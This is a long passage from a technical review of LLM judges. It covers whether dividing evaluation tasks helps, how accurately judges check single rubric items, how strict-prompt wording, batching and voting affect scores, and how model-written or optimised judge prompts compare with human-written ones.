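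| Criterion | ρ with people, G-Eval | ρ with people, CheckEval | κ between judges, G-Eval | κ between judges, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Agreement between judges rose by far the most for relevance, but the average correlation with people's ratings did not rise, and nine of the 12 models had a lower correlation. For coherence, agreement between judges rose much less, but every model's correlation with people's ratings improved.

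LLM judges can agree with each other more than people do. On the relevance questions, κ was 0.88 among the three large open models and 0.53 among three people who answered the same questions about 100 of the summaries.

The checklist also measures something slightly different from the original ratings. Lee and colleagues had people answer the checklist questions for 20 summaries and compared the results with the original 1–5 ratings from other people. The correlation was 0.69, even though no LLM was involved. One reason may be that the original raters didn't follow the definitions closely. For fluency, they often seem to have rated how easy a summary was to read, while the checklist covers grammar and formatting.

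### When only one judge has seen human scores

In *Does Task Decomposition Improve Automatic NLG Evaluation?*, Marcheggiani and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether dividing the task improves the evaluation of natural language generation (NLG), meaning text written by a program. They found no gain over a fair undivided baseline, and traced earlier gains to human labels that the divided methods had used as training data.

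In an invented example, editors who care only about accuracy rate four news summaries, and a judge scores each summary on three criteria.

| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity | Plain average | Editors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.33 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.33 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 | 5 |

If an undivided judge knows nothing about these editors and gives each summary roughly the plain average of its scores, its rank correlation with their ratings is only 0.21. The divided method first learns, from other summaries the editors have rated, that accuracy predicts their ratings. It then puts all the weight on accuracy, and its rank correlation is 1.

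The divided method also had information about what the editors wanted, so a paper that reported this as a gain from dividing the task may be crediting the wrong cause. A single sentence, "These editors care only about accuracy," could have given the undivided judge the same information.

HD-Eval fits its weights to human scores. In the main comparison, Liu, Yang and colleagues fitted the weights on half of the human-rated data and tested on the other half, while the undivided GPT-4 judge was not fitted to any human scores. They also replaced the fitted weights with a plain average of the scores, which comes closer to measuring the effect of division alone. The table gives Pearson's r.

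| Texts | Undivided GPT-4 | Divided, plain average | Divided, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.617 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| Sentences generated from hotel data | 0.436 | 0.406 | 0.510 |

The plain average kept about a fifth of the gain on news summaries and about two thirds on chatbot replies, but it did worse than the undivided judge on the hotel sentences. Even the plain average depends partly on human scores, since HD-Eval uses them to choose which criteria to split further.

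The size of the gain also depends on the measure. On summaries, rank correlation rose from 0.513 with the task undivided to 0.530 with a plain average and 0.535 with fitted weights. This gain is much smaller than the gain in Pearson's r, and most of it remained with a plain average. Fitted weights may help Pearson's r more because the method trains them to predict the human scores themselves, not just their order.

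Another HD-Eval test gives more support for dividing the task. Liu, Yang and colleagues kept the fitted weights but used only the first layer of broad criteria, which gave an r of 0.576 on summaries, 0.535 on replies and 0.448 on hotel sentences. The full set of narrower criteria did better on all three, so the labels alone don't account for the full result. But a statistical model can often fit raters' judgments better when it has more scores to weigh, so narrower criteria may help mainly when there are labels to fit.

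### What a fair baseline receives

A fair baseline gets everything the divided judge gets except the division, including the definitions, the reference answers and the human-labelled texts.

The undivided judge must also be able to use the labels. A designer can put some labelled texts in its prompt as examples, or use them to revise its rubric. Rescaling its scores to match the human average isn't enough, because that changes neither r nor ρ.

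A few human labels can greatly improve agreement. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model writes programs that grade search results. Sixteen human labels per search topic raised the programs' agreement with assessors (α) by 0.10 to 0.17, and more than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The paper suggests that the labels helped by showing where the assessors drew the lines between grades, which the written guidelines did not specify.

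The same labels also raised α for ordinary LLM judges. Giving the labels only to the programs would have overstated their advantage. When both had the labels, the programs still beat a judge based on Claude Sonnet, by 0.117 on one test collection and 0.037 on another.

Some of the gains from dividing the task didn't come from fitting to human labels. CheckEval's main results didn't use human scores to set weights, and when Lee and colleagues tried fitted weights, the correlation fell for 10 of the 12 models. Thomas and colleagues also raised κ by 0.21 without training labels, by asking for topicality and trustworthiness first.

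But a divided prompt can have other advantages. People chose the narrower aspects that CheckEval's questions cover, using the benchmark's definitions and earlier research. Lee and colleagues ran G-Eval with its original prompts, which didn't include that work. Their comparison can't rule out that an undivided prompt listing the same aspects in a paragraph would have produced some of the same improvement.

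### Dividing the answer or the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested division with more of these differences removed. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and said whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partly supported. The four prompts had similar levels of detail, and each used a single call:

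1. List the claims in the candidate and check each against the reference.
2. Use a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported details, without listing claims.
3. List the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each one.
4. List and check the claims in both.

The ASQA dataset has ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several interpretations. Zhang made 200 complete answers by copying the references and 200 partial ones from the first half of each question's list of short answers. The table shows how often each judge gave the right label.

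| Judge | Divide candidate | Undivided rubric | Divide reference | Divide both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Every judge did worse when it divided the candidate than when it used the undivided rubric. As with the Millbrook summary, checking the claims an answer makes doesn't reveal what it leaves out. GPT-4.1 identified only 16% of the partial answers as partial when it divided the candidate, compared with 87% when it divided the reference.

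The undivided rubric had an advantage because it mentioned completeness and the main prompt for dividing the candidate didn't. So Zhang tried other wordings, including one that asked for completeness. In a smaller test with Opus on ASQA, every undivided wording still beat every wording that divided the candidate, with 88–94% correct against 78%.

Dividing the candidate answer into claims worked better on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions. All four judges tested, including Sonnet 4.6, were 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than with the undivided rubric. Checking claims one by one may make it easier to spot that a misconception contradicts the reference.

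These results show which errors each design can find, but they don't measure agreement with people. The reference-side judge's check is almost exactly the one that defines a partial answer in ASQA, so its high accuracy there isn't surprising. One author separately labelled 60 examples by hand and was less strict about completeness. By those labels, dividing the candidate beat the undivided rubric for every judge, the reverse of the ASQA result. A designer therefore needs to know how much the human graders care about omissions before choosing what to divide.

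Similar doubts about division predate LLM judges. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) tested models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Several earlier studies had found that splitting the article or the summary into sentences helped these models detect factual errors. The 2022 paper compared levels of division from whole documents to parts of sentences and found that finer division isn't always better. Extra context helped on some datasets but not all. Small changes to existing scoring methods also improved results, so comparing a new way of dividing texts with a poorly tuned alternative could make it look better than it is.

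The rule for combining small judgements can also cancel out their benefit. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a small model scored candidate answers to questions, and the system used those scores under different rules. Compared with taking the most common answer, one rule lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points. Another, which kept the most common answer unless there was specific evidence for replacing it, raised accuracy by 6.7 points. The test had only 30 questions, so these differences amount to three answers and two answers. The paper's broader point is that averaging seven separate scores still produces only one number.

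### Removing a rubric is a different test

Some experiments that seem to support dividing the task show only that a judge needs criteria. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with writing experience rate texts by nine language models for 200 writing tasks, which involved filling a gap in a text, expanding an outline, revising a draft or writing from scratch. The researchers then paired the texts and checked how often GPT-5.2, as the judge, preferred the same one as the people did.

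| Judge prompt | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Revise | Write from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the rubric lowered agreement with people by 10 to 20 percentage points. This is good evidence for giving the judge a rubric, but it doesn't show whether dividing the task helps, because removing the rubric also removed information about what makes a text good. A test of division would need to keep every sentence of the rubric and compare one call for the whole rubric with separate calls for its parts.

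The reference text mattered even more. Without it, the judge agreed with people on only 56% of the pairs written from scratch, where guessing would give about 50%. For this kind of task, a designer with limited time would probably improve agreement more by finding a good reference text than by splitting the rubric.

### Where dividing the task may still help

Division may help weaker judges more. CheckEval's largest gains came from models that did badly with a single score, but these included GPT-4o, so small models aren't the only ones that can benefit. Zhang's results suggest that division has a larger effect on weaker judges, whether it helps or hurts. On ASQA, dividing the reference helped GPT-4.1 by 21 percentage points and Gemini Flash Lite by 17, compared with 12.5 for Opus, but dividing the candidate hurt the two weaker models about twice as much as it hurt Opus. A designer using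 a cheap model should therefore test division on labelled texts before relying on it.

Dividing the task also seems useful for long lists of requirements, because a judge giving one overall score can easily overlook an item. DeCE's results support this, with the reservations above. But a long list doesn't always need dividing. Zhang also used QAMPARI, a dataset whose questions have at least five correct answers and sometimes more than ten. The undivided rubric was already right more than 99% of the time on these questions. Dividing the reference brought no clear gain and used 63–69% more tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. Comparing two lists of names is easy, though, and a legal requirement may be harder to check.

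A user may also need to see why a text got its score, even if the score is no more accurate. Lee and colleagues describe a chatbot reply that people gave the top score for naturalness. G-Eval gave it 2 out of 5 with no explanation. CheckEval gave it 0.88, and its answers showed that the only fault it had found was a sentence that didn't directly relate to the topic.

Showing a judge its own smaller judgements can correct some wrong verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four judges that had to say whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or conflicted. They often picked a side when the evidence was mixed. In a divided version of the task, each judge first listed the evidence on each side, then gave its verdict in a second call with that list in the prompt. This corrected 24 of 44 such errors (55%) for one judge, and between 42% and 44% for the other three.

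It also created new errors. Most of the strongest judge's apparent gain came from calling more claims conflicting overall, including some that weren't. Yet the lists were often better than the verdicts. For 68% to 85% of the claims with mixed evidence, depending on the judge, the lists matched a separate check of how the same model read the evidence. A person reading the lists could have caught some of the cases where the judge had found evidence on both sides but still picked one.

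## How reliably can a judge check a single rubric item?

The best judges check a clear rubric item about as accurately as trained people do, but they still get roughly one item in ten or twenty wrong. Random mistakes at that rate have little effect on an average over many items, but they matter much more when a text must pass every item. Mistakes that all go in the same direction distort both the average and the pass-or-fail result.

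### Research reports and coding transcripts

Peng and colleagues tested this with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 rubric items that people had labelled as met or unmet. 1,615 of the items concern research reports written by AI systems, which average about 7,000 tokens. The other 843 concern transcripts of coding agents, models that edit software by running commands and reading the results. These transcripts average about 49,000 tokens. A typical item for them is that the agent read a file before editing it.

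The items are clearer than many real rubric items. The researchers removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date given. Two groups of annotators then labelled every item separately. The groups agreed on 90.4% of items (κ = 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

Eighteen judges checked the items one at a time. The table shows the balanced accuracy of seven of these judges, in percent. Guessing would score 50.

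| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Of the eighteen judges, Gemini scored highest on reports and GPT-5.4 scored highest on transcripts. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was within seven points of the best judge on reports but 18 points behind on transcripts, so a cheap judge that works well on one kind of text may do poorly on another.

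The human reference is the average of the two annotation groups' scores. On transcripts, the groups scored 94.8 and 86.2, so GPT-5.4 beat the lower-scoring group and trailed the higher-scoring one by about five points. The reference also overstates human accuracy, because when both groups made the same mistake, it became the official label, and a judge that gave the right answer was marked wrong.

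Shorter texts can still contain difficult items. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, collected 3,486 items that check whether a chatbot followed its instructions. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the Easy items and 56% on the Hard ones. However, models produced most of the labels:

1. Four judges checked each response against its whole checklist, and the researchers kept only the items on which the judges disagreed.
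2. The same judges checked each of those items separately. If they now agreed, the item became Easy, with their shared verdict as its label.
3. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed their arguments. If those two models agreed, the item became Hard.

People later checked 160 labels and agreed with 85% of them. The Hard set consists of items on which four judges had already disagreed, and o3, which scored highest on it at 85%, had helped produce the labels. The results show that some items are difficult for most judges, but not how often a judge makes mistakes in ordinary use.

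Some of those items don't need a language model. GPT-4o judged only 61% of items about required order correctly, while GPT-OSS-120B judged 95% correctly. A short program can often check order, length or format more reliably than either model.

### Accepting too little or asking for too much

Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error in the wrong verdicts of leading judges, one of which was that some judges passed answers that only partly met an item. For example, one item required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and its industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion.

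Other judges added requirements that the item didn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described GitHub's filters for code matching public sources, because the report hadn't explicitly called the filters a necessary mitigation. A judge can also replace one requirement with another. One item required the coding agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user's request was in English.

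The same judge can be strict on one kind of text and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as mandatory when judging coding transcripts, but accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on transcripts and strict about facts and formatting in reports. A correction for strictness that works on one task may therefore make the judge worse at another.

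Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 often made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on transcripts, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that errors depend more on the judge than on the item. But the overlap is still higher than expected by chance. If two judges each got 8% of items wrong independently, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the items that at least one of them got wrong.

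*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found more evidence of shared errors. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Taking the median verdict of several judges never did significantly better than using the most accurate judge alone.

### Judges that are stricter than experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts and three LLM judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) checked AI-written research plans against the same rubric items, such as whether a proposed method was fully automated. The judges agreed with most experts 89–98% of the time when those experts thought a plan failed an item, but only 22–49% of the time when they thought it met the item.

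Much of this gap probably came from the instructions. The judges also had seven general guidelines, on matters such as cost, justification and level of detail, and an item counted as met only if the judge found that the plan breached none of them. The experts usually passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. A judge could therefore fail an item because the plan's solution was expensive, even though the experts had accepted it.

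Extra guidelines may not be the whole explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their judges no such list, yet on six of the seven graded datasets all three of their main LLM judges scored texts lower on average than people did. The two researchers suspect the human raters followed conventions that the written rubrics didn't mention.

### Strict and flexible wording

A designer can try to correct how strict a judge is by adding an instruction. Peng and colleagues tested two such instructions on a fifth of RuVerBench. The strict instruction was to pass an item only if the text met it explicitly and completely, and to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible instruction was to accept paraphrases and equivalent wording. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy from the default prompt, in percentage points.

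| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Transcripts, flexible | Transcripts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The judges are listed from best to worst by their score on the full set of transcripts. On transcripts, strict wording hurt the three better judges and helped the three weaker ones. Weaker judges may overlook more missing steps, and if so, strict wording would help them by making them mark more items as failed. It could also make a better judge mark items as failed when the agent had met them. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6, the best of the six, had the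 second-largest change under the strict prompt.

Wording mattered less on reports. Flexible wording had little to add there, because the default prompt already asked the judge to accept equivalent wording.

The transcript results depend on very few items. Only 145 of the 843 coding items in the full set are unmet. At the same rate, the subset would have about 29 unmet items, about three of them in the planning category. Changing the verdict on one of those three would move the overall score by about four points, because the score averages four categories and gives met and unmet items equal weight. Rerunning the same prompt usually changed the score by about a point or less, so the larger effects are probably real for these items, but they may not carry over to other items.

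Another option is to rewrite unclear rubric items. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. CheckEval's relevance questions had a similar effect.

### Checking items together or one at a time

Checking several items in one call saves money because the judge reads the text only once. Peng and colleagues found that batches of two to four items changed balanced accuracy on research reports by −6.5 to +2.3 points. On coding transcripts, every judge did worse with four or five items per call. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.

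Transcripts may be harder to check in batches because the evidence for each item can be spread across many commands, edits and repairs. Formatting may also cause part of the loss. A batched call has to return a structured list, and the researchers' program assigned random verdicts when it couldn't read an answer, so one badly formatted list could make several verdicts random.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that batching rubric items lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings with medical and scientific questions. Accuracy was measured against labels chosen by a vote of three stronger models, not by people. Batching made the small judge Qwen2.5-3B pass more items, especially in the early and middle parts of the list. It affected the larger GPT-OSS-20B much less.

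Pan and colleagues report that judges are clearly more accurate when they check one item per call. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82% with single items and 70% with the whole checklist, and Qwen2.5-32B's was 77% and 70%. But the way they built the dataset favors single checks. They used only items on which four judges disagreed when checking them as part of a list, and the Easy labels were the verdicts those judges agreed on when checking each item separately. Because GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges and Qwen2.5-32B was not, Qwen2.5-32B's gain is a better guide to the benefit of single checks, though the choice of items may have inflated it too.

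Newer judges may handle batches of rubric items better than older ones when the texts are short. Rao and Callison-Burch compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two cheaper classifiers. Giving the three judges the whole rubric at once hardly changed how they compared with the classifiers. Checking one criterion at a time cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, so batching saved little. Batching saves more on long texts. Checking ten items separately on a 49,000-token transcript means processing about 490,000 tokens of transcript, although some providers charge less for repeated text.

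The order of the explanation and the verdict may matter too. In Pan and colleagues' single checks, writing a rationale before the verdict raised balanced accuracy by about seven points for GPT-4.1 and eight for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with giving no rationale. But Zhang and colleagues got the highest accuracy in five of eight settings when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. They suggest that when a weak judge explains first, an inaccurate explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

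### Asking the same judge again

A judge can give different verdicts on the same item, so a designer can ask it several times and take the majority. Peng and colleagues found that three votes raised balanced accuracy on transcripts by 0.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the judge, while five votes changed it by −0.1 to +4.3 points. On reports, five votes raised it by at most 1.1 points. The researchers recommend starting with three to five votes because more usually added little.

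Voting helps only when the judge is usually right about an item. If p is the chance that a single verdict is correct, the chance that a majority of three is correct is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge has a 0.8 chance of checking an item correctly, taking the majority of three independent votes raises that chance to 0.90, and five votes raise it to 0.94. If the chance is 0.3, three votes lower it to 0.22 and five lower it to 0.16. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items in the subset. Its score rose by 0.6 points with three votes but fell by 3.6 with nine, because voting made it more likely to be wrong on those items.

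Some judges are so consistent that taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts changes little. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of items across eight runs. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, compared nine LLM verdicts with two people's verdicts on each of 852 items. A single LLM verdict agreed with a person 89.9% of the time on average, and the two people agreed with each other 89.6% of the time. Taking the majority of all nine LLM verdicts raised agreement with each person by only about one percentage point.

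Disagreement between judges may be more useful as a warning. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three judge models failed to agree on 616 items, and three human experts also disagreed on 60% of them. A designer could rewrite such items or send them to a person.

### How item errors reach the total

If a rubric has ten items and a judge gets each one right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all ten verdicts will be right in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). To raise that to 90%, the judge would have to get each item right about 99% of the time.

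The total number of passes is much steadier. Each verdict has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the total over ten items has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.09), or about 0.95 items. If the text meets five items and fails five, wrong passes and wrong fails cancel on average, so the expected total is still five.

Errors on different items don't cancel out when a text must pass every item, so this judge would reject 65% of texts that meet all ten. It would pass a text that fails one item only about 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁹), because it would have to miss that failure and judge the other nine items correctly.

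The direction of the errors also matters. The table compares this even-handed judge with a strict judge, whose only errors are failing 20% of met items, and a lenient judge, whose only errors are passing 20% of unmet items. On a text that meets five of the ten items, each of the three judges makes one error on average.

| Judge | Average total when the text meets 5 items | Accepts a text that meets all 10 | Accepts a text that meets 9 |
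|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 5.0 | 35% | 4% |
| Strict | 4.0 | 11% | 0% |
| Lenient | 6.0 | 100% | 20% |

Grading more texts reduces random error but not bias. Across 100 texts that each meet five items, the random error in the strict judge's average total shrinks to about 0.1 items, but the average is still one item too low.

The choice of judge can substantially affect a total. Pan and colleagues had three judges check the same responses from one model against whole checklists, without explaining their verdicts. GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the requirements as met, while GPT-4o marked 80%. When the judges checked one item at a time and explained their reasoning, the gap between the highest and lowest totals narrowed from 25 points to 12.

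A strict judge can still rank texts correctly, but strictness shrinks the differences between their scores. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the majority verdict of the three judges matched the experts' on about 35% of met items and 97% of unmet ones. At those rates, a plan that meets eight of ten items would score 2.9 on average, and one that meets seven would score 2.5. The one-item difference shrinks to about a third of an item, while each total has a standard deviation of about 1.4 items, even if the errors are independent.

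A judge's errors on the same text are often correlated, because a judge that overlooks part of a transcript may get several items wrong at once. If the even-handed judge's errors have a correlation of 0.3 on a text that meets all ten items, the standard deviation of the total nearly doubles, from 0.95 to 1.8. When every item must pass, clustered errors do less harm than independent ones, because they leave more texts with no errors. A designer can also require only the essential items to pass and average the rest. With two essential items and independent errors, the even-handed judge would accept 81% of the texts that meet both.

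## Can a model write a better judge prompt than a person?

A model can usually improve a plain judge prompt if it has texts that people have graded and can test each new version against their grades. There is little evidence that rewriting the prompt without those grades brings the judge's scores closer to the ones people give. Few studies give a person the same graded texts and the same number of attempts, so it is still unclear whether a model can write a better prompt than a careful person.

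### Two meanings of metaprompting

Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, used the word for a way of answering questions. One model acts as a conductor and consults "expert" copies of itself:

1. A program puts the question into a template that explains how to call on experts.
2. The conductor either answers or names an expert, such as a mathematician, and writes instructions for it.
3. The program sends those instructions to a fresh copy of the same model, which sees nothing else.
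4. The program adds the expert's reply to the conductor's prompt, and the conductor decides what to do next.
5. The cycle repeats until the conductor gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

A conductor grading the Millbrook summary would choose both the roles and how to divide the task. It might ask a fact-checker to compare the summary with the article, then ask an editor whether it reads clearly. But Suzgun and Kalai tested the method on tasks such as number puzzles, chess problems, school maths and sonnets, not on judging. With the method and a tool for running Python code, GPT-4 did 17.1% better on average than with ordinary prompting. This is weak evidence that the method would help a judge, because code can rarely check a judge's answer.

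In work on judges, metaprompting usually means that a model writes or rewrites the judge's prompt:

1. A designer writes a metaprompt, which contains the existing rubric and instructions for improving it.
2. A model returns a new prompt.
3. The judge uses that prompt for every text.

The conductor writes new instructions for each question, whereas a rewritten rubric stays the same, so people can read and test the rubric before they use it.

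### The rubric of "Dr. Elena Vargas"

Dev and colleagues published both their metaprompt, which they adapted from guidance by Anthropic, and a rubric it produced. The metaprompt tells the rewriting model that it is an expert in assessment and requires the new prompt to include:

- an expert persona for the judge
- exact conditions for each score
- worked examples
- instructions for unusual cases
- a fixed format for the score and the reasons for it

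The rewriting model also gets the original rubric and a random sample of the benchmark's questions. It gets no expert-graded answers, so it has to guess how the experts applied the rubric and invent the worked examples.

In the published case, OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote a rubric for persuasive essays by school students. The original describes each score from 1 to 6 in a paragraph. The new version opens with an expert role, "Dr. Elena Vargas", who has a doctorate in applied linguistics and ten years' experience designing rubrics. Tests of such roles give little reason to expect her biography to help.

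The other changes matter more. The judge now rates five dimensions from 1 to 6 and uses rules to combine the ratings into an overall score. The model also added requirements. The top level for argument includes anticipating counter-arguments, which isn't in the original rubric. The top level for evidence includes "text-based examples" and skilful use of quotations, although RAND told its human graders that the essays didn't need to refer to any source text.

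These are the rules for the overall score, with the wording shortened:

| Score | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 6 | Level 6 on all five dimensions, or on four with level 5 on the other |
| 5 | At least level 5 on argument, evidence and organisation, and at least level 4 on language and grammar |
| 4 | At least level 4 on argument, evidence and organisation, and at least level 3 on language and grammar |
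| 3 | At least level 3 on argument, evidence and organisation, and level 2 on at least one dimension |
| 2 | At least level 2 on argument, evidence and organisation, and either two dimensions at level 1 or one at level 1 and one at level 2 |
| 1 | Level 1 on any dimension, or an essay that is off-topic, incoherent or under 50 words |

The rules don't work if the judge applies them literally, even though they look precise. Dev and colleagues don't report this problem, but you can easily check it by trying some sets of ratings.

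| Argument | Evidence | Organisation | Language | Grammar | Scores that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |

An essay at level 3 on every dimension doesn't qualify for a 4, and it doesn't qualify for a 3 either, because it has no dimension at level 2. If its grammar were worse, it would get a 3. This mistake may come from the original rubric, where an essay that scores 3 has "one or more" of several weaknesses. The model seems to have turned this into a requirement for at least one rating of 2.

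Every essay that meets the rule for a 2 also meets the rule for a 1, because it has a dimension at level 1. The judge could avoid the overlaps by starting at the top of the list and taking the first score that fits, but the prompt doesn't include that instruction, and adding it wouldn't fill the gaps.

Five ratings from 1 to 6 can combine in 7,776 ways, and 2,117 of those combinations (27%) fall in the gaps, where no score fits. Some would be rare in real essays, but others describe a middling essay with similar ratings throughout, which is not unusual.

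The worked examples have a different fault. In the one that scores 6, the essay is only a greeting and the start of one sentence, followed by an ellipsis. The model's explanation praises its five-paragraph structure and its examples of library tutoring and clean-ups, none of which are in the essay, so the example doesn't show a judge what a strong essay looks like.

Even so, most of RAND's judges graded essays about as accurately with the rewritten rubric as with the original, although metaprompting did much worse on some other tasks. The judges probably relied on their overall impression when the rules gave no answer. That would limit the damage from bad rules, but a person couldn't then use the rules to predict or check a score. A short program that tries every combination of ratings would have found the gaps in the rules before grading began.

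### Searching through many prompts

A rewritten rubric is a single attempt. Prompt optimisation makes many attempts and keeps whichever agrees best with labelled texts. RAND used an optimiser called MIPROv2, which is part of DSPy, a toolkit for building systems out of calls to language models. DSPy's documentation describes three stages, which for a judge work like this:

1. **Collect examples.** The program runs the judge on labelled texts and keeps the ones it grades correctly as possible examples for the prompt. It can also take labelled texts directly. It puts these together in several sets.
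2. **Write instructions.** A model reads a summary of the data, a summary of the program, some of the examples and a random tip such as "be concise". It then writes several versions of the instructions.
3. **Choose a combination.** The program tries different pairings of instructions and example sets on small batches of texts. From time to time, it tests the pairing with the best average on the full validation set, and in the end it returns the one that did best there.

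Ten versions of the instructions and ten sets of examples make 100 pairings, and testing them all would take a lot of computation. The third stage therefore uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts from the results so far which pairings are likely to do well, and the program runs more of its trials on those.

The default batch has 35 texts. If a judge is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on a batch that size has a standard deviation of nearly seven percentage points, so one batch can't reliably show which of two similarly accurate prompts is better. The program therefore averages over batches and then uses the full set.

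The first stage has a drawback for judges. If only texts that the judge already grades correctly can become examples, the texts it gets wrong are left out, and those may be the most useful. Adding labelled texts directly avoids this.

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced the original version, MIPRO, in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. Across seven test programs, they found that good examples often mattered more than good instructions. Instructions became more important when a task had conditional rules, as many rubrics do. One limitation they noted is that MIPRO writes all the instructions before the search begins, so it can't use the results to write better ones.

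### Learning from written feedback

GEPA, a later optimiser, revises its prompts during the search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a cycle that starts from one simple prompt:

1. The program picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of labelled texts.
2. A model reads the prompt, the judge's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new version.
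3. If the new version does better on the same batch, the program adds it to the pool and tests it on a separate set of labelled texts.
4. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The program then returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

The only feedback MIPROv2 gets on a prompt is a score, such as 0.7. GEPA can also use an explanation, such as a grader's note that a summary failed because it gave the wrong month. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding such notes to the training data when human graders have written them.

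GEPA is also unusual in that it sometimes revises a prompt other than the one with the best overall score. Suppose prompt A grades the first three of four texts correctly and prompt B grades only the fourth correctly. GEPA keeps B and picks it for revision a quarter of the time, because B is the best prompt for one of the four texts and may contain a useful rule that A lacks.

In tests with two models, GEPA's overall gain was 13%, more than double MIPROv2's 5.6%. The tasks included maths, answering questions from several documents and following instructions, but none involved grading texts as people would. Maths problems have correct answers, so the program gets reliable feedback on its prompts. When it writes a prompt for a judge, the reliability of the feedback depends on the people who graded the texts.

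### Working backwards from expert scores

AutoCalibrate is an earlier method designed specifically for judges. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, who later developed HD-Eval, had GPT-4 work out the scoring criteria from experts' scores:

1. GPT-4 sees a few texts with their expert scores and writes criteria that would explain them. It does this many times with different texts. For news summaries, the settings give 60 drafts for each quality, such as fluency.
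2. The judge grades the labelled texts with each draft, and the program keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts'.
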